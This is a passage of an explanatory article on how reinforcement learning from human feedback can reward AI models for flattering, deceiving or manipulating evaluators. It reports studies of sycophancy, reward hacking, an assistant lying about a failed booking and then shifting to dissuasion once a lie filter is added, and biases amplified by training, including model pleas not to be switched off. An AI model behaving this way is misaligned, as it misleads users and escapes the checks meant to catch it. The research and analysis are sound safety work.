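# Unintended incentives from safety measures in reinforcement learning from human feedback

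## How human feedback trains a model and why it can reward manipulation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. Developers apply it after a much longer first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model that has been through only the first stage mostly continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model of the same size that had gone through RLHF and related training gave only the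 name and the dates of his two terms.

RLHF is now one of several techniques that developers collectively call post-training. Others include instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers are devoting a growing share of their effort to these checkable tasks. Human judgement still matters most for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer is clear, tactful, or useful to the person who asked.

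Because the ratings rely on human judgement, a model can get better ones by giving better answers or by flattering, misleading or manipulating the rater. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are changes to the feedback, the raters, the training data or the testing that are meant to make the trained model safer. But a safeguard also changes which behaviour gets the most reward, and that behaviour may not be honest.

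### The training loop

The usual template comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with prompts, mostly requests that customers had typed into an earlier version of the system. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 of these prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a starting model that at least behaved like an assistant.

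Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgements because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

People cannot rate every answer a model produces over a long training run, so the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly an answer would rate. It takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired contests:

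$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. To fit the scores, training minimises a loss for each comparison between a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

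$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other answer, and about 1.31 if the chosen answer scores one point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. The rater's choice is the only information about the answer in the formula, so truth and the customer's interests affect the loss only to the extent that they influenced that choice.

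In the last step the language model itself changes. Reinforcement learning calls the system in training a policy: here, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One prompt and one answer make up a complete episode. If nothing held the policy back, it could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined a reward model with a penalty of this kind. The full objective is

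$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other. The second term is the KL penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its old habits and a small one lets it chase reward. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

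$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies an answer's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. An answer that was rare at the start can become the usual one if its reward is high enough.

The method works as its designers hoped in many respects. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often (21% of the time against 41%). The worry about manipulation concerns cases where the answers people approve of are not the best ones.

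### Whose judgement it is

About 40 paid raters judged InstructGPT's answers for training, and any two of them agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness first in the ratings used to train the policy. The raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first only when evaluating the finished model, because the researchers said those were what they really cared about.

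Developers can also train models on ratings from users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs the company nothing, comes from the person who needed the answer, and reflects the satisfaction the company wants to sell. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give these as reasons for the growing interest in training on such ratings. Each rating judges one answer rather than comparing two, so the pairwise loss above does not apply directly. They used a related method that learns from separate sets of approved and disapproved answers.

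A third possibility is a judging model, a language model given written instructions for telling good answers from bad. It is cheap and can run continuously, and developers use it to score or reject answers. "Evaluator" here means any rater, user, reward model or judging model.

The kind of manipulation that training can reward depends partly on who evaluates the answers. A policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge a given answer, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a good deal during a conversation, and a policy can learn to treat different users differently. Williams and colleagues therefore expect users to be more vulnerable than raters to feedback gaming, their term for when a model wins good ratings by harmful means such as flattery, deception or manipulation.

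Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns from human approval rather than from a record of what was desirable, and that a policy can exploit the difference. They describe an experiment in which people watched a flat image of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. It learned this without any understanding of human eyesight, because its raters approved of a movement they could not tell from a real grasp.

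### What an incentive is

In this field, "incentive" has a narrow meaning. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that an incentive exists for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. Saying that the robot hand had an incentive to fool people therefore doesn't imply that it was trying to. Researchers can use this definition to ask whether RLHF creates an incentive to mislead without first settling whether language models want anything.

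Under this definition, a model can have an incentive to manipulate without doing so. Training may be too short or the data too limited for the model to find the rewarded behaviour, or the model may not be capable of it. Policy updates use answers that the policy has produced, so a manipulative tactic that never appears in those answers is never rewarded. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, because it can learn manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for a process of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective, and they concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

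Researchers disagree about how far reward shapes a model's own aims. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that the trained system need not care about reward at all. If a person presses a button each time a robot drops litter into a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's routines for spotting and carrying litter. A desire to have the button pressed is only one of many things that might develop alongside those routines. The essay covers the family of algorithms that InstructGPT used, but acknowledges that it does not work out what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large omission here, because such a model has already learned from a great deal of text about people and how they judge things.

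Most of what follows does not depend on resolving this dispute. If flattery gets higher ratings than candour, training makes flattery more common, whether or not the policy represents a person being flattered.

### A test for incentives to influence people

A model's answer can change the beliefs and mood of the person giving feedback. Whether training rewards such changes depends on how the parts of the training process connect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to determine this from a causal influence diagram. In these diagrams, one kind of node represents the system's decision, another represents its reward (which the paper calls utility), and the rest represent whatever else matters in the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second.

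Take any variable $X$ in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ when the system's ability to affect $X$ makes a difference to its reward. They express this with a counterfactual. Let $U$ be the reward under a best possible policy, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ alone took the value it would have had after some other decision $d$, with the actual decision otherwise left in place. The incentive exists if, for every best policy, the two have different averages:

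$$\mathbb{E}(U_{X_d}) \neq \mathbb{E}(U)$$

They then prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through $X$, to the reward, so one can find the candidates without the numbers.

Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the user's later opinions lie on a path from decision to reward. If people click more predictably when they feel strong emotion, the system can gain by showing posts that provoke it. The opinions the user held before seeing the posts also affect the clicks, but the posts can't change those opinions, so the system has no incentive to control them.

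The same diagram applies to an assistant trained on ratings. Its answer affects what the evaluator believes, such as whether a calculation is right or a task is done. That belief affects the rating, which is the reward. The answer can also affect the rating through the evaluator's mood, for example by including a compliment. As with the posts, the opinions the evaluator held before reading the answer are not on the path from answer to reward. Training can still reward the assistant for guessing those opinions from the prompt and agreeing with them. This is one form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or of that person's interests.

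In the standard loop, no person sees the policy's answers while it trains. They are scored by a reward model, which has no feelings to influence, so a strict diagram of that stage alone would not include a rater. An indirect incentive to manipulate remains, because the reward model has learned to predict the verdicts of people whom earlier answers had already impressed, reassured or misled, and it now scores similar wording well. Developers can also repeat the loop and collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, so those answers can again influence the people judging them. When developers train on users' own ratings, the answers can influence the raters from the start.

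The test cannot tell a faint incentive from an overwhelming one, because an arrow in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another, not how strongly. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) conclude that a diagram can establish the absence of an incentive to influence something but never its presence. Whether the incentive exists, and how large it is, depends on how easily an answer sways people and how much their ratings change as a result. Carroll and colleagues add that a system that earns reward over many exchanges has more opportunities to influence people than one that earns it in a single reply.

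The test also doesn't show whether the influence is bad. A correct explanation and a convincing falsehood both raise their ratings by changing what the evaluator believes, so they follow the same causal path. Developers can't simply remove that path, because an evaluator who learned nothing from an answer could not judge it. Some methods cut particular causal links between a model's influence on people and its reward, but most safeguards leave the path in place and try to change how the model influences the evaluator's beliefs.

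### Safeguards and a failed booking

Developers can use several kinds of safeguard. They can change the source of the feedback by adding judgments from users or other models to those of paid raters. They can select raters more carefully or give them more information. They can filter bad examples out of the training data, or run a detector that looks for lies and withhold reward when it finds one. They can also use adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke the model into misbehaving before release, and then train on the results. Assessing any of these safeguards requires working out how it changes the rewards for every behaviour open to the model, including behaviours nobody had considered.

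An example with invented numbers, similar to a situation that Williams and colleagues simulated, shows how a filter can go wrong. A customer asks an assistant to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the customer cannot see. The assistant can admit the failure, claim that the booking went through, or talk the customer out of the trip. A thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. Customers dislike bad news, so they approve of the admission 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the lie and 60% for the dissuasion. The developer then adds a filter that catches 90% of lies and gives them a reward of 0. It catches no dissuasion because it looks only for false statements.

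| What the assistant does | Average reward without the filter | Average reward with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the booking failed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Claims that it succeeded | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Talks the customer out of it | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before the filter was added, lying received the highest reward, followed by dissuasion, which received twice as much as honesty. The filter gives lying the lowest reward and leaves the reward for honesty unchanged, so dissuasion now ranks first.

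The model's final behavior also depends on the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model admits the failure 90% of the time, lies 5% of the time and dissuades 5% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the best policy, training without the filter produces a model that lies in 91% of cases and is honest in 4%. With the filter, lies fall below 1% and honest reports rise to 47%. But dissuasion rises from under 5% of cases to 53%, so a developer who measured only the rate of lying would mistakenly think the problem was solved.

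A heavier penalty makes the starting model's good behavior last longer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the filtered model is honest 88% of the time, while at 0.05 it talks the customer out of the trip in about 96% of cases. All of these runs use the same filter and differ only in the weight of the penalty, which limits how freely the model can pursue reward.

If a filter catches a share $q$ of dissuasion attempts, their average reward in this example falls to $0.6(1-q)$. Honesty's average reward of 0.3 is then the highest only if $q$ is more than a half. If the filter also wrongly rejects a third of honest reports, honesty's average reward falls to 0.2, and the filter must catch more than two thirds of dissuasion attempts. That may be hard, since an assistant can put a customer off with true remarks about the weather in New York. When Williams and colleagues added a filter to their simulated version,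 the model shifted from lying to dissuasion.

The other way is to raise the reward for the honest report. Without any filtering of dissuasion, evaluators would have to approve of an admitted failure more than 60% of the time. The two remedies can also be combined. If approval of the honest report rose only from 30% to 45%, a filter that caught just over a quarter of the dissuasion would be enough.

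## How preference comparisons amplify what evaluators overlook

Raters who only slightly prefer one kind of answer can end up with a model that gives that kind of answer almost every time. The reason lies in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two kinds of answer. Suppose a user has stated a mistaken belief and the model can either agree or correct it. If agreement earns $\Delta r$ more reward than correction, then

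$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\,\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose the model initially agrees 20% of the time, agreement has a reward advantage of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The starting odds of agreement are 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.85 and the agreement rate to about 65%.

A one-point lead is a sizable flaw, since it means that agreement wins 73% of comparisons. But a much smaller preference has the same effect if the penalty is lighter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{\Delta r}$ is the odds that agreement wins a comparison, so training multiplies the starting odds of agreement by these winning odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a 55 to 45 preference is raised to the tenth power, which also comes to about 7.4, and agreement again rises from 20% to 65%. The table gives the final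 agreement rate for other combinations, always starting from 20%.

| Agreement wins | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of comparisons | 21% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% | over 99% |
| 73% | 40% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

The procedure is not designed to reproduce the raters' proportions. If 55% of them prefer agreement, the trained model will not necessarily agree 55% of the time. Some combinations of $\beta$ and starting rate give that figure, but the formula matches the raters' proportions in every case only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is evenly split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces the mismatch to the use of the starting model in the objective, and argues that replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance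 would not remove it. An initially rare answer stays rarer than the raters would like if the penalty is heavy, and becomes far more common than they would like if it is light.

Dropping the reward model does not help either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This method, DPO, is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, and many developers of open models use it, but it has the same optimum and so the same exponential.

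### How far people's judgements favour agreement

Given the table, it matters how often raters prefer agreement, and whether they prefer it even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. With other qualities held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and the exact ranking of the predictors varied with the details of the analysis.

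A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. It used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was, on a seven-step scale, in three datasets of human comparisons, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws its raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers received the same grade.

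Much of the preference for agreeable answers was also reasonable, since a good assistant ought to agree with valid claims. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer was favoured by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets diverged on invalid claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that much depends on who is asked and how, and that the data do not support the claim that people generally reward flattery.

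That is a fair reading of the judgements, but a gap of a few points is not reassuring by itself, because small gaps can have large effects. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 52.5% in Community Alignment. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting agreement rate of 20%, the formula gives final rates of about 90% and 40%. This calculation is crude because it applies an average over all prompts to each one and counts every win as an effect of agreement, though some may have had other causes.

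The reward model can add its own distortion before the policy is trained. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. People mildly disliked the exaggerated versions on average (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people had picked it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one. They favoured sycophancy only about as often as people did, but language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

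### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when training makes a model more sycophantic. They count an answer as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Real answers of either kind vary in reward, so a single gap $\Delta r$ is not enough. Let $M_{\text{agree}}$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers that the starting model would give to a prompt, and $M_{\text{correct}}$ the same average over its corrections. Rearranged into odds, their result is

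$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}$$

Sycophancy on that prompt therefore increases exactly when $M_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $M_{\text{correct}}$. If training is very light, the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues describe a reward that meets this simpler condition as tilted towards agreement.

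Under heavier training, the highest-scoring answers of each kind dominate the averages, and the simpler condition can give the wrong prediction. In an example with invented numbers, all corrections score 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are blatant flattery and win only 1% of the time. The blatant answers pull agreement's average reward about 0.1 below that of correction, so the reward is not tilted towards agreement. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that began by agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 93% of the time, almost always tactfully. Raters who punish only obvious flattery could produce this pattern. A few outstanding corrections can likewise move a model towards honesty even when the average correction scores poorly.

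The starting model also matters. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident of the right answer barely shifts, because it has almost no agreeing answers to reweight. This protects the model only when training is fairly gentle. With a one-point reward advantage and $\beta$ at 0.1, an agreement rate of one in a thousand rises to 96% under the formula, if training runs long enough for those rare answers to appear.

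To test how often real reward models favor answers that agree with a mistaken user, the researchers adapted factual questions from existing tests. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, but said they weren't sure. In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

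Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. These reward models scored the corrections higher on most prompts, but in a large minority of cases training pushes towards the user's mistake.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact share. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contain no clear mistake. For instance, in one printed example the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small compared with those leading companies use.

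The researchers next checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N, drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. This applies the pressure of the reward without further training, and the pressure grows with N. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward was tilted towards agreement, and less on the others. Some agreement between tilt and behaviour was expected, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers. The result is still informative because the tilt carried over to answers from a different model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. A version of that model trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, was also more sycophantic than the version before training, though this compares only one pair of models.

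Best-of-N is harsher than KL-penalised training in one respect, because it selects the top-scoring answer however small the margin. If every agreeing answer scored a hundredth of a point above every correction, one agreeing answer among sixteen would be enough for an agreeing answer to win. A model that agreed 20% of the time would therefore produce an agreeing winner in 97% of best-of-16 draws.

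Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would reward agreement with a falsehood. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture, but did not test, that if the second reason matters much, the bias toward agreement should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens when a company trains on its users' ratings.

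### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Their proposed correction leaves the raters alone and changes the reward. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not. On prompts where that view is false, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

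This penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate. In the opening example, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels all of agreement's advantage and leaves the rate at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies meeting this limit, the corrected one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of what else the model learned in training. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy that the model started with.

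The penalty requires information that developers often lack. They need to know which prompts contain false beliefs, and if they knew that in general, they could mark the answers right or wrong directly. Penalising agreement on every prompt would remove this requirement but would also penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Developers also need a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out, and if training rewards undetected agreement, the policy will shift towards endorsements that the detector classifies as neutral, much as the filtered booking assistant shifted from lying to dissuasion. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps only the average level of agreement across those prompts steady, so agreement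 can still rise on some and fall on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but a cruder version has had some success. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score answers for sycophancy, and subtracted that score from the reward. They then asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. A sycophantic model gives more praise when the user likes the poem and less when the user dislikes it. As N rose to 32 in best-of-N sampling, this gap in praise widened under the ordinary reward and narrowed under the corrected one.

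Picking the best of 32 answers tests a probe far less severely than a full training run would, because the policy never adapts to the probe's mistakes. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. Their method also needs access to the reward model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

### Flaws that come with better answers

In the examples so far, raters liked the flaw at least somewhat. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that training can also amplify a flaw that evaluators dislike, as long as it tends to appear in the better answers. A comparison records which answer the evaluator preferred, but not why. The answers usually come from the model being trained, so if that model tends to pair a flaw with good work, the comparisons will contain the same pattern. The researchers call the result alignment tampering. The name suggests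 a scheming model, but this can happen without the model intending it or knowing that it is being trained.

Their main experiment used a harmless, easily counted flaw: needless mentions of "AI". They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of answers to prompts containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but mentioned AI in nearly every sentence. The other left AI out and told the user to do harmful things without any warning. The trained model gave biased answers, meaning those that mentioned "AI", to 42.4% of prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of prompts without it.

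The next step was a fairly standard version of RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison pair. Only the winning answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of these pairs, while only the losing answer did in 0.12%.

When two answers differed in little besides the keyword "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similarly matched pairs. It reversed the evaluator's preference because the keyword had strongly predicted which answer won in those rankings.

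To check that this was not caused by using a language model as the judge, the researchers had 20 people each choose the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. Of the 993 usable results, 36.05% had the keyword only in the best answer and 1.31% only in the worst. People judging carefully by the stated criteria would have produced much the same dataset.

Optimising the reward then amplified the bias, as the formula predicts. On a mixed set of 500 prompts, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO. Best-of-16 raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source dataset contain "can you", so a rate of 1.00 means the habit had spread well beyond the prompts that first triggered it. Ratings of overall quality rose along with the bias, so a developer who tracked only quality would have considered the run a success.

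The PPO run used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, which barely restrained the policy. This weak penalty was probably not decisive, since DPO reached the same rate with $\beta$ at 0.1. In the matched pairs, the keyword raised the reward by about 0.61 points. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds by roughly 450, enough to raise a rate from 19% to 99%.

Hahm and colleagues varied the set-up and found that the effect did not depend on the phrase "can you". When the model paired the keyword with higher-quality answers on all prompts, best-of-16 raised the bias rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. Biased answers did have to be better than the others for the rate to rise. When they were only slightly better, the rate still tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%, but when the two were about equally good, it did not increase. Best-of-N also amplified nine less innocuous biases, including sexist and militarist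 propaganda, promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and pleas by the model not to be switched off.

One safeguard is to use a reward model that was not trained on the tainted comparisons. The researchers tried four highly rated ones, all of which scored text without the keyword higher in matched pairs, but best-of-N with these reward models still raised the bias rate. Their selections were correct because the biased answers were better. Reward models can only select from the answers the policy produces, and few of those were both good and unbiased.

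The tainted comparisons can also increase bias by themselves, though to a lesser extent. When the researchers used them to train two ordinary models with no built-in pairing of bias and quality, the bias rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The researchers also mixed biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, and a 5% share was enough for the resulting reward model to amplify the bias about as much as the original dataset had.

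### Detection and attempted fixes

The proposed detection method tests for a split between good biased answers and bad unbiased ones. For each prompt, it takes 512 answers, divides them into high-reward and low-reward halves, and finds the direction in the model's internal representations that best separates the halves. A statistical test then checks whether new answers form two clusters along that direction. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method can also provide a clue about the trigger.

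The method is much less reliable for individual prompts. It caught 56% of the prompts containing the trigger, but 56% of the prompts it flagged did not contain the trigger. Hahm and colleagues think this is partly because reward models also separate good unbiased answers from bad ones, which can produce two clusters where there is no bias. A subtler pairing of bias and quality would presumably produce fainter clusters and be even harder to detect.

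They first tried to mitigate the bias by collecting feedback repeatedly, as many developers do. In each round they took the best model so far, gathered comparisons of its answers, added these to the old data, trained a new reward model, and restarted the policy's training. The bias climbed much as before in the second and third rounds, climbed more slowly in the fourth, and was largely suppressed in the fifth. This happened because the improved models mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so the keyword no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Pairs in which both answers had the keyword grew from 3.12% of the data to 64.52%, while pairs in which only the preferred answer had it shrank from 41.21% to 16.88%. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

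The same trade-off appeared in tests of three reward models designed to resist reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers intended. InfoRM tries to discard information that does not help predict preferences, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds comparisons against answers taken from other prompts. The win rate below is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the starting model, with ties counting as half a win.

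| Reward model used with PPO | Bias rate reached | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

WARM was if anything worse than an ordinary reward model, scoring the keyword version higher in 96.8% of matched pairs. Averaging can smooth out errors that differ between reward models, but these models had all learned the same error from the same data. InfoRM keeps whatever helps predict preferences, and the keyword did help predict them, so the method had little basis for discarding it. None of the three could determine from the data whether the evaluators had wanted quality or the keyword.

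In all of these experiments, Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained a link between bias and quality into the model, and in the main experiment the difference in quality was very wide. The study therefore shows that RLHF amplifies such a link once it exists. They call it an open question whether models develop one by themselves, but point to earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also picked up a political leaning. This suggests that good and unwanted qualities can become linked without anyone intending it.

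Agreement is a likely candidate for such a link. Users are often right, and when they are, the answer that agrees with them is usually better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that these comparisons reward agreement for a good reason but may still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. They did not test whether this happens. If it does, raters who never favoured a falsehood could still train a model to endorse its users' false beliefs.

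## Training on users' ratings

Raters who follow a company's guidelines apply preferences that its researchers defined, but users may care about other things. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to train Meta's chatbot on its users' reactions.

Users' ratings also arrive all the time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns programmers' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor also trains the model in simulated coding environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates an answer, the company can train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of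 training.

Users often rate advice about their own lives, usually before they have seen how it turns out. By the time they rate it, they may have told the model a lot about themselves.

### What users approve of

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, which found that people like an assistant that takes their side. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic for only some of them.

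Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the live chats, those who used the sycophantic version also judged themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the results, so the preference does not seem limited to unusually gullible people.

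Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a classifier to flag conversations that could give the user a distorted picture of reality, and conversations in which the user left a moral judgement or a personal decision to the model. Each kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

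However, approval was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had already acted on the model's judgement or script. Those signs often included regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how the conversations were selected, but they also suggest that some users would withdraw their approval if asked later. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not found out that it was false, so waiting longer to collect their ratings would not help.

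These data can't establish that the risky answers caused the approval, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used best-of-N, with N up to 32, on 360 synthetic prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selection by this reward model didn't change the rate of such answers much, whereas users' thumbs ratings had favoured them.

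### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

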